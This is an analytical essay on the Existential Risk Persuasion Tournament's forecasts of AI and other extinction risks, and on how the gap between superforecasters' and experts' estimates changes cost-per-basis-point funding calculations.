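# What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament implies for cost-effectiveness estimates of existential-risk reduction

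## The tournament, its results and the price of a basis point

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. For a long time, estimates of these risks came from individual authors. The most cited is the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the total risk over roughly the next hundred years at one in six. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to collect estimates from many people, using common definitions, and to have those people argue with one another. It reported the results in July 2023.

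The results matter to some funders and researchers who compare projects by what it costs to remove one basis point of existential risk. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of absolute probability, for example the step from 3.00% to 2.99%. Many of these funders and researchers are in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. Their comparisons often start from an estimate of how large the risk is. Both groups of forecasters in the tournament rated artificial intelligence the most likely cause of extinction, but their final estimates of that risk differed by a factor of about eight.

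### Participants, stages and rewards

The institute recruited superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election. The experts worked on a particular risk (AI, nuclear weapons, biology) in universities, companies or think tanks. Williams, in one of the institute's posts on the results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in the institute's post on AI risk, reverses the figures, but this must be a mistake, since the same post lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

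The tournament had four stages, which Ezra Karger, an economist who led the project, described in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made individual forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in all. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023), which uses the forecasts as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, puts the number of questions at 59. Every participant had to answer the questions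 about existential risk and also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

The organisers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also put money in escrow to reward accuracy on short-run questions, with payouts in 2024 and 2030 set by a scoring rule, a formula for grading probability forecasts against outcomes. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scoring rules of this family are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

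None of this works for forecasts about 2100. Few people will work harder for a small bonus at the end of the century, and nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) had set out before the tournament began. Each participant gave their own probability, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers without seeing them. The closer those predictions came, the better the score. If the target group is good at reasoning its way to the truth, the surest way to predict its answer should be to reason towards the truth as well. Karger acknowledged that everything depends on the target, since someone predicting a random New Yorker's opinion on a hard question might do best to say 50%.

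The institute's report relies mainly on participants' stated beliefs. On the long-run questions, no money depended directly on those beliefs, and participants were rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts.

### The median forecasts

In the XPT, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe meant more than 10% of humans dying within five years. The median forecasts of extinction caused by AI were as follows.

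| By the end of | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (29 people) | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

At longer horizons, the gap between the two groups' estimates widens in percentage points, but the ratio shrinks. The expert figures also come from few people. The 3% that others now quote as the expert view is the median of 29 answers, and individual answers varied widely in both groups.

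The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median expert put it at 12%. For all causes together, the institute's release post, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. But the two groups gave virtually the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, where forecasters can use a long natural record.

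Superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk from AI even when both assumed that the technology would arrive. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a list of many capabilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. After the tournament, the institute also asked for forecasts conditional on artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arriving by 2070. On that condition, the superforecasters who answered put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell from about nine to six.

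Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth by this measure, the reciprocal score, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though there were only five such experts. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, and that they had no advantage in predicting experts' answers.

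### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. The median probability of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the first, private round to 0.38% at the end among superforecasters, and from 6% to 3% among experts. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve, and that ratio carries over to any calculation that multiplies by the probability. Karger put little weight even on the halving. It is statistically significant by conventional standards only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and news about AI safety during those months might have influenced the experts as much as the superforecasters did.

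Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation for the stalemate. Ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities according to the strength of new evidence, should have changed their forecasts after exchanging their best arguments for four months. Participants may instead have looked for confirmation of what they already thought, and done so more freely when the outcomes that could prove them wrong were further away. Two findings fit this account. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events would soon show whether they were right. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

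A more innocent interpretation of the first of those findings is that people can agree about the next two years and disagree about the next eighty because the next two years carry little information about the rest. Karger made this point to Rodriguez and Harris, saying that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

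Some participants who commented on the release post had more mundane explanations for the persistent gap. They said the debate took place in written comment threads, where replies could take more than a week, and by then people had forgotten their own reasoning. One recalled a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another had kept wanting to set up calls. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is decent evidence that this kind of exchange does not close the gap between the two groups, but weaker evidence that other methods would also fail.

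### From a probability to a price

To turn a forecast into a cost-effectiveness estimate takes three quantities. The baseline risk, *r*, is the probability of the disaster if nobody makes the intervention. The relative reduction, *f*, is the share of that risk which the intervention removes. *C* is what it costs. With *r* and *f* written as fractions,

risk removed = *r* × *f*

cost per basis point = *C* / (10,000 × *r* × *f*)

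The factor of 10,000 converts a probability to basis points. Suppose a risk is 3% and a project that costs $1.5 billion would remove a twentieth of it. The project would reduce the risk by 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 15 basis points, at a price of $100 million per basis point.

In this literature, "0.01% of existential risk" nearly always means 0.01 percentage points, so cutting a 3% risk by that much leaves 2.99%. It is easy to confuse this with cutting the risk by 0.01% of itself, which leaves 2.9997% and removes only about one thirty-third as much risk.

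The formula also leaves out other risks. If several disasters threaten, preventing one helps only if none of the others happens. A commenter on the fund proposal described below gave an extreme example. Eliminating a 1% risk lowers total risk by 100 basis points if there are no other dangers, but if there is also an independent 99% risk, the total falls only from 99.01% to 99%, or one basis point. To be exact, one should therefore multiply *r* × *f* by the probability that no other disaster happens. At the XPT's totals of 1% and 6%, this correction is at most a few per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty in *r* and *f*.

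The tournament's headline questions yield candidates for *r* but not for *f*, and spending on a large risk does little good if nobody can reduce it. In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, even though the superforecasters' median for AI extinction was well under 1%. When asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters ultimately put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they regarded AI as underfunded at present. If so, they did not see a low *r* as a reason to stop funding work on AI risk.

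### Where the unit and the funding bars came from

In November 2021 Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities, which advises effective altruist funders, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much it would be rational to pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. The question had a practical purpose, because no project can be worth more than eliminating the entire risk it addresses. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth *X*, a project that eliminated asteroid risk would be worth at most 1% of *X*. For climate change, which Ord put at one in a thousand, the ceiling is ten times *X*.

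The answers ran from tens of millions of dollars to $100 trillion, largely because people were answering different questions. Some worked out what a basis point is worth. If only people now alive count, 0.01% of seven billion is 700,000 lives, which comes to $3.5 billion at $5,000 a life, about what the best global health charities need to save one. A respondent who also counted future generations got $333 billion with a discount rate of 3% a year, and $100 trillion with a rate of 0.01%. Others estimated the going price of a basis point, given the available projects and money. One gut estimate was $1 billion. Another respondent, using a method they called wrong, started from a guess that grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as grants in global health, and got $34 million to $340 million.

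A funder with a limited budget needs the second kind of number. Its funding bar is the highest cost per basis point it will accept. That bar can be far below what a basis point is worth, just as people pay much less for most medicine than they would if they had to.

The lower of two bars in circulation, about $100 million per basis point, comes from Zhang. Zhang wrote of feeling "pretty bullish and comfortable" about funding work at that price where there were "resilient estimates" of the reduction and, when pressed, added that much depended on the word "resilient". At $300 million, Zhang leaned towards funding if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against full funding but favoured research and seed money, and well above $10 billion, Zhang was against funding. Zhang based these figures on thin evidence, extrapolating from a single unnamed intervention that people had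 recently come to think worth funding, then adjusting for probable bias and for money that might arrive later.

Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) later used the range of $100 million to $1 billion as its target. It proposed a new funder that would give between $30,000 and $10 million in seed money to projects that, if all went well, could each remove more than one basis point. The fund was mainly to support areas other than AI safety and AI governance, because Zhang thought those fields lacked the strategic clarity needed for such a calculation. That concern is relevant when people apply the unit to AI. In a note added in September 2022, Zhang called the figures "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", worried that others would rely on them too heavily, and guessed that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower. By then Zhang had no real plans to start the fund.

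The other bar is the median of those that various people had stated, collected in a later post on the same forum. It is a reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $460 million per basis point (10⁻⁴). The median is based on opinions rather than measured projects, but it does suggest that Zhang's $100 million was on the demanding side.

Both bars are prices for reducing existential risk, but the XPT asked about extinction. Zhang's question covered any catastrophe that would permanently leave Earth-originating intelligent life with less than half the value it could otherwise have achieved. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive could well qualify, yet it would not count as extinction in the tournament. This difference probably affected the forecasts. Teams defended low numbers partly by arguing that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little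 reason to spend resources killing them, which casts doubt on extinction but not on a loss of control. An XPT median used as *r* is therefore likely to understate the risk that the bars price, and to make a project look more expensive than it is. The collection of bars assumes that people would have named similar figures for extinction. It also notes a complication in the other direction, that extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if humans left worthy successors, perhaps advanced AI itself.

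## How the disagreement changes a cost-effectiveness estimate

Suppose a project costs $100 million and would remove 1% of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. If that risk is 3%, the AI experts' median estimate, the project removes three basis points at about $33 million per basis point. If it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, the project removes 0.38 of a basis point at about $263 million per basis point. A funder with Zhang's bar of $100 million per basis point would accept the project on the experts' estimate but reject it on the superforecasters'. A funder with the $460 million bar would accept it on either estimate.

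A project with this cost and effect meets the $100 million bar if the baseline risk is above 1%, and the $460 million bar if it is above about 0.22%.

### Earlier dates

The groups' forecasts are much further apart for 2050 and 2030. Here is the example if the project removes 1% of the risk up to each date.

| Risk by the end of | Basis points removed (experts) | Price per basis point (experts) | Basis points removed (superforecasters) | Price per basis point (superforecasters) |
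|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 3 | $33 million | 0.38 | $263 million |
| 2050 | 1.1 | $91 million | 0.03 | $3.3 billion |
| 2030 | 0.02 | $5 billion | 0.0001 | $1 trillion |

The groups' medians for 2050 differ by a factor of 37. The project narrowly meets the $100 million bar on the experts' median, but on the superforecasters' median its cost per basis point is seven times the $460 million bar. For 2030, the project fails both bars whichever group is right, even though the medians differ by a factor of 200. The superforecasters put the total risk by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 0.01 basis points, so no programme could reduce it by a full basis point. Even eliminating it for $100 million would cost $10 billion per basis point. The experts put the risk at 0.02%, or two basis points, so a $100 million programme would have to eliminate half of it to meet the $100 million bar.

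Which date to use depends on when the project has its effect. Research on today's AI systems might lower the risk until 2050 and then become obsolete. It could then reduce only the risk before 2050, which is more than a third of the century's total on the experts' medians but about 8% on the superforecasters'. The 37-fold gap between the two groups' 2050 medians would then apply even if the funder cares about the whole century.

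Over very long periods the disagreement may be small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Those outcomes are much broader than extinction, so the percentages cannot be used directly in the example. But they suggest that part of the disagreement is about when AI will do serious harm, and a project funded now probably has more influence on the coming decades than on later centuries.

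### Where the baseline enters

If extinction would destroy something of value *V*, removing one basis point of risk is worth *V*/10,000, whether the risk starts at 3% or at 0.38%. The baseline matters in the example only because the project is assumed to remove a share of the risk. An analyst could instead estimate the reduction directly, say from the chance of a particular kind of accident and the chance that the project would prevent it. If that reduction were three basis points, the cost would be $33 million per basis point regardless of the tournament's medians, as long as the initial risk was at least three basis points.

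The baseline can also affect the bar. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before its publication, derives one bar by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by the total risk (7% to 30%), which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. With the same money, a lower total risk gives a higher bar. With $9 billion and the XPT's totals for extinction from all causes, the bar would be $15 million per basis point on the experts' 6% and $90 million on the superforecasters' 1%.

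The example project misses both bars, by a factor of 2.2 on the experts' numbers and 2.9 on the superforecasters'. The eightfold disagreement nearly disappears because the comparison now depends on AI's share of the total risk, which is about half for the experts and 38% for the superforecasters. Missing such a bar would not rule the project out. NunoSempere intended it as an ambitious target, and thought funders should be eager to pay prices below it and refuse prices above roughly $3 billion.

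### Whether the project removes the same share for both groups

So far the relative reduction in risk has been 1% for both groups, for simplicity. But people's reasons for thinking a risk is low can also be reasons to expect a project to reduce it by a larger or smaller percentage.

Some participants with low forecasts expected other people to solve the problem. Hadshar quotes a team whose optimists thought that "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". Another team pointed to the growth of AI safety research and thought that forecasters tend to underestimate defence. On this view, the low baseline already includes a lot of successful safety work, which an additional project might duplicate. If the superforecasters expect the project to remove only 0.5% of the risk, its price on their median doubles to $526 million, and it fails the $460 million bar too.

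Someone who forecasts a low risk and thinks AI systems are fairly easy to control may also expect a good project to remove a large share of the remaining risk, whereas a pessimist may think hardly anything would help. According to the same post, one team's pessimists did not seem to think regulation was possible. If the superforecasters would expect a 3% reduction, the price based on their median forecast is $88 million, which is within the lower bar. The two groups would arrive at the same price only if the superforecasters expected a reduction about eight times as large as the experts did.

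Other arguments for a low forecast have less obvious implications. If extinction is unlikely because an AI would not bother to kill people in remote places, a project that prevents AI from escaping human control could still remove the same share of the extinction risk as it would under a high forecast. But if the reason is that advanced AI will arrive late, work done today may be out of date by then and remove a smaller share. Assuming the same share under both forecasts is therefore a reasonable default, but the eightfold gap in price could easily be wider or narrower.

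### Averaging the two medians

A funder who cannot choose between the groups can give each median a 50% chance of being right. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point because the Forecasting Research Institute found the groups about equally accurate on short-run questions. The expected baseline is then 1.69%, the average of 3% and 0.38%. The project removes 1.69 basis points in expectation, at $59 million per basis point.

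The funder should average the amount of risk removed, because it spends $100 million in either case and is uncertain about how much risk the money will remove. Averaging the two prices instead gives $148 million, which would lead a funder with a $100 million bar to the opposite decision. That figure is the expected cost for a buyer who has promised to buy exactly one basis point at whatever price.

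Averaging prices instead of the risk removed per dollar can produce a much larger error when the uncertainty is wide. NunoSempere modelled the cost-effectiveness of technical AI safety research using broad ranges for the risk the field has removed so far, the number of people in it and the cost of employing them. The median price was $27 million per basis point of risk removed, but the mean was about $94 billion, because in some cases the research removed almost no risk, which made the price enormous. Averaging the risk removed per dollar and then converting to a price gives about $7 million per basis point.

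A funder should average the two risk forecasts rather than the prices they imply, which gives the higher forecast most of the influence. With equal weights, the resulting price is at most twice the experts' price, however low the superforecasters' forecast is. For 2050 it is $177 million, compared with $91 million using the experts' median and $3.3 billion using the superforecasters'. The original project meets the $100 million bar if the funder gives the experts' median at least about a 24% chance of being right.

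### The spread within each group

Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts gave probabilities from about one in a thousand to near certainty. In the example, the cost per basis point would be about $1 billion at the lowest of those probabilities and $1 million at the highest.

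Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, pooled the answers of all 163 participants who forecast AI extinction and converted them to annual risks. The 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th. These percentiles correspond to risks by 2100 of about 37% and one in a million. The project would cost under $3 million per basis point of risk reduction at the 95th percentile and about $1 trillion at the 5th.

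Because the answers are so far apart, the choice of average greatly affects the estimate. The table shows each of Grilo's annual averages converted back to a risk by 2100 and applied to the example.

| Average of the pooled forecasts | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 8.9% | $11 million |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% | $100 million |
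| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.43% | $234 million |

The highest annual risk in the table is about 22 times the lowest, so the choice of average can matter more than the choice between superforecasters and experts. Grilo left out seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival. Including them would lower the arithmetic mean by only about 4%, but even one zero would make the geometric mean zero and the price calculated from it infinite.

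If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct, for the same reason that 1.69% was correct for the two groups. But a few very high answers largely determine that mean, and some answers were careless. One participant complained in the comments on Hadshar's post of having seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be correct.

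The median is much less sensitive to such answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation on the short-run questions. That is a good argument for using the median to summarize what a group believes, but a weaker one for using it in an expected-value calculation, where a minority's high forecast should count in proportion to the chance that the minority is right. The $59 million figure is a compromise that uses medians within the groups and a mean across them.

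### What a government might pay

The disagreement matters less if the buyer would pay a much higher price. Hadshar's personal post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* considers the US government as a buyer, using a standard method of cost-benefit analysis. The method converts a risk into expected deaths and multiplies these by the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It then discounts the result, counting future benefits for less than present ones.

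The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 implies about 1.5 million expected deaths in the United States. Reducing that risk by 1% would prevent 15,000 of them. At $7 million a life, near the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this is worth $105 billion. Discounting at 3% a year until 2100 reduces the value about tenfold, to $10.5 billion. The same calculation with the experts' forecast of 3% gives about $83 billion. Both results equal roughly $28 billion per basis point of risk removed, because the value of a basis point does not depend on the baseline risk.

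By this standard, the $100 million project returns about 100 times its cost on the superforecasters' median and 800 times on the experts'. It would still break even at a baseline risk of about 0.004%. The disagreement therefore doesn't change the decision unless the government considers only the years to 2030. Over that period, Hadshar values a 1% cut at about $20 million on the superforecasters' numbers, less than the project costs, while the experts' numbers would make it worth about $4 billion.

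Hadshar calls the calculation unsophisticated and its workings unchecked. It probably gives too low a value because it assumes that all the deaths happen at the end of the period, where discounting is greatest, and ignores people who would never be born. A commenter noted that charitable funders can save a life for about $5,000 elsewhere, so they have little reason to pay $7 million to save one. If each death worldwide is valued at $5,000, with the same discounting, the 1% cut is worth about $200 million on the superforecasters' median and $1.5 billion on the experts'. Both values exceed the project's cost, but the superforecasters' value is only twice that cost.

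### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2024) makes more elaborate use of the tournament's forecasts of biological risk. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a later version of the study mentioned earlier, examines whether it is good to speed up science if this also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. His model compares normal progress with a one-year pause in science. The pause lowers people's income and health somewhat but delays the dangerous period by a year. He runs the model with forecasts derived from both groups, although there were only 14 biosecurity experts.

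Once the dangerous period begins, the superforecasters' answers imply an extra 0.0021% chance per year that any given person dies in an engineered pandemic. The experts' answers imply 0.0385%, about 18 times as much. As long as Clancy counts only these deaths, the difference has little effect on the estimated return on science. With the superforecasters' numbers, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With the experts' numbers, it does 48 times as much. In a simpler model of health, the multiples are 326 and 239, respectively. In his preferred model, science does net harm only if the extra annual risk reaches about 0.13%, more than three times the experts' figure.

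The conclusion changes when Clancy adds the possibility of extinction, for which the experts' implied annual risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. It then depends on the value of the future that extinction would destroy, which he measures in years of the world's present welfare. With the experts' estimates, faster science does net harm if the future is worth more than 95 to 472 such years, depending on the health model. With the superforecasters' estimates, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare should therefore want to slow science down if the experts are right and speed it up if the superforecasters are.

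He also expresses the break-even points as discount rates, assuming that population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year. Someone should prefer the pause if they discount future welfare by less than about 1.4% a year using the experts' numbers, or less than about 0.05% using the superforecasters'. The lowest rate in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis is 1.1%, which lies between the two.

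Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees even odds that it is already too late for the pace of science to affect the danger. If it is not too late, he sees even odds that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He accepts that the losses in that 6% could outweigh the gains in the other 94%, but he declines to calculate an expected value because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

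If one does the calculation anyway, the experts' forecasts largely determine the result, as they did for AI. Weighting the groups three to one in his formula, with his preferred health model, puts the break-even value of the future at about 490 years of present welfare. If his two other doubts reduce the expected loss from extinction to a quarter of its original value, the break-even value rises to about 2,000 years, still roughly a tenth of the figure for the superforecasters alone.

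## Whether a change of one basis point can be measured or forecast

All of these prices assume that someone can know when a project has removed a basis point of risk. For human extinction, no one can measure the change by counting disasters with and without the project, and forecasters almost certainly cannot distinguish a 2.99% risk from a 3.00% risk. An analyst could calculate the change by multiplying the baseline risk *r* by the share *f* that the project removes, but there is much less evidence about *f* than about *r*.

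### Counting disasters

Imagine a long series of independent events, each with the same chance of disaster, and an observer who wants to know whether that chance is 3.00% or 2.99%. A disaster is 1.003 times as probable if the chance is 3.00%, and an escape is 1.0001 times as probable if it is 2.99%. The observer multiplies these ratios together as the events come in. If *p* is the true chance and *q* the rival, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about this many events on average:

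*n* = ln 20 / [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The expression in square brackets is the average evidence from one event, on a logarithmic scale. For 3.00% and 2.99% it is about 0.00000017, so an observer who already knows the two candidate values needs about 17 million events. An observer who had to estimate both rates, by comparing cases with the project and cases without it, would need roughly 70 million.

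By the same formula, the disagreement between the tournament's two groups would take far fewer events to settle. Telling the experts' median of 3% from the superforecasters' 0.38% takes about 80 events if the truth is 3%, and about 160 if it is 0.38%. Insurers routinely settle questions of that size. But the period to 2100 happens only once. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts' median by a factor of about eight, though nobody would be left to record it. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that outcome will have been 0.9962/0.97 = 1.027 times as probable under the superforecasters' median as under the experts'. Someone who began by giving the two medians equal chances of being right would then give the superforecasters' median a 50.7% chance.

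The tournament's question about catastrophe is slightly more informative, because most people could survive the event and learn from it. A catastrophe caused by AI would favour the experts' forecast of 12% over the superforecasters' 2.13% by a factor of 5.6, while a century without one would favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of 1.11.

### Judging forecasters by their other forecasts

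If extinction itself cannot show who is right, a forecaster's record on other questions can't either, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast separate sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates the probability of every rarer event. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

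They estimate that telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and a trillion under the Brier score. G's floor, *ε* = 0.01, matters for only 1% of events, and even there it worsens G's score very little. The average gap between the two forecasters' scores is of the order of *ε*² under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³ under the Brier rule. Luck makes the scores vary much more than that, and the number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, which gives 1/*ε*⁴ (10⁸) and 1/*ε*⁶ (10¹²).

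The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only where G's floor applied, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. An examiner who looked only at the events that G put at 1% would need one or two thousand of them to see that they happen half as often as G said. If a forecaster keeps saying 1% about events whose true chance is one in a million, about 300 that fail to happen are 20-to-1 evidence of exaggeration. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

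A million resolved forecasting questions can expose a bias but are far too few to distinguish 3.00% from 2.99%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about that many questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

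Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, which does not depend on sample size. A forecaster's record is evidence only about questions like those in the record. Few people would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction is also unlike anything forecasters have been tested on. They see no similar past events from which to take a frequency and no theory from which to derive one, so they call the forecasts "feelings dressed up as numbers". Asteroids are different because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones.

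They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, and should choose measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They exempt private decision makers, for whom they think such forecasts may be helpful. Most of the people who use dollars per basis point are private funders, so the exemption covers them, but the doubts about the numbers apply to them as much as to governments.

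One of their doubts, that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range, matters less to a funder. They infer this from the infinite penalty that the logarithmic score gives for assigning 0% to something that happens. But as they say in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the mean of the range, which is the figure used in an expected-value calculation.

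In a published reply, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus argued that people who call a risk "negligible" are also forecasting, but in a word that readers interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. The employee also defended forecasts as a way to track changing evidence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February, while press commentary was divided.

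This is a good defence of stating probabilities. It is weaker support for their accuracy, because the invasion question had an answer within months and resembled earlier crises. The reply's author doesn't try to defend fine distinctions, and thinks the details of the distribution matter less to a policymaker than the warning signs and scenarios that the exercise brings out.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that governments rely much more on such forecasts. AI forecasting models with read-only access to the code and research notes of leading AI companies would estimate the chance of specific dangerous events over the next one to twelve months, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. The models would need to distinguish a large risk from a small one, which is much less demanding than estimating a change of one basis point.

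### Very small probabilities

Even professionals make mistakes with small numbers. The Metaculus reply contains an example in which a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

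The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger problem when it put the tournament's questions to the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and of extinction caused by AI 2%. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The institute then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

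The AI figure had fallen by a factor of 600,000. In the example of the $100 million project that removes 1% of the risk, the cost per basis point would rise from $50 million to $30 trillion.

The new answers are hard to believe. Ord's estimate for asteroids alone, about one in a million this century, is well above what the public now gave for all causes of extinction combined. The old answers may be no better, since people who see a percentage sign may think of the range from 1 to 99. The institute changed the answer format and added the list at the same time, so we cannot tell from the survey which had the larger effect. One reader proposed separating the two effects by showing some people the rare events as percentages and giving others the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as a die landing on five.

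A follow-up gives some evidence that the list of events affected people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used the lowest option to say that the risk was very low. In either case, their answers were not precise to a basis point.

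A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants would have been harder to sway than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The forecasts lend this some support. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so they were willing to use very small numbers. But another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would still change the estimates enormously.

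The wording of a question can affect experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about future milestones in two logically equivalent ways. Some gave the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of having happened, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The wording affected the answers to every forecasting question, and the survey team averaged the two versions. Those questions concerned dates, so the result does not show how much wording would change experts' estimates of small risks.

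The obvious test is to give superforecasters and experts the second version of the public survey. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not done so. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, it had named better ways to ask people for low probabilities as one of five topics for follow-up research, and in July 2025 it still listed such methods among its forthcoming work. Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment on questions with known answers, such as how often lightning kills people. Some ways of asking seemed to give more accurate answers than others in the forecasts collected by then from a few hundred people.

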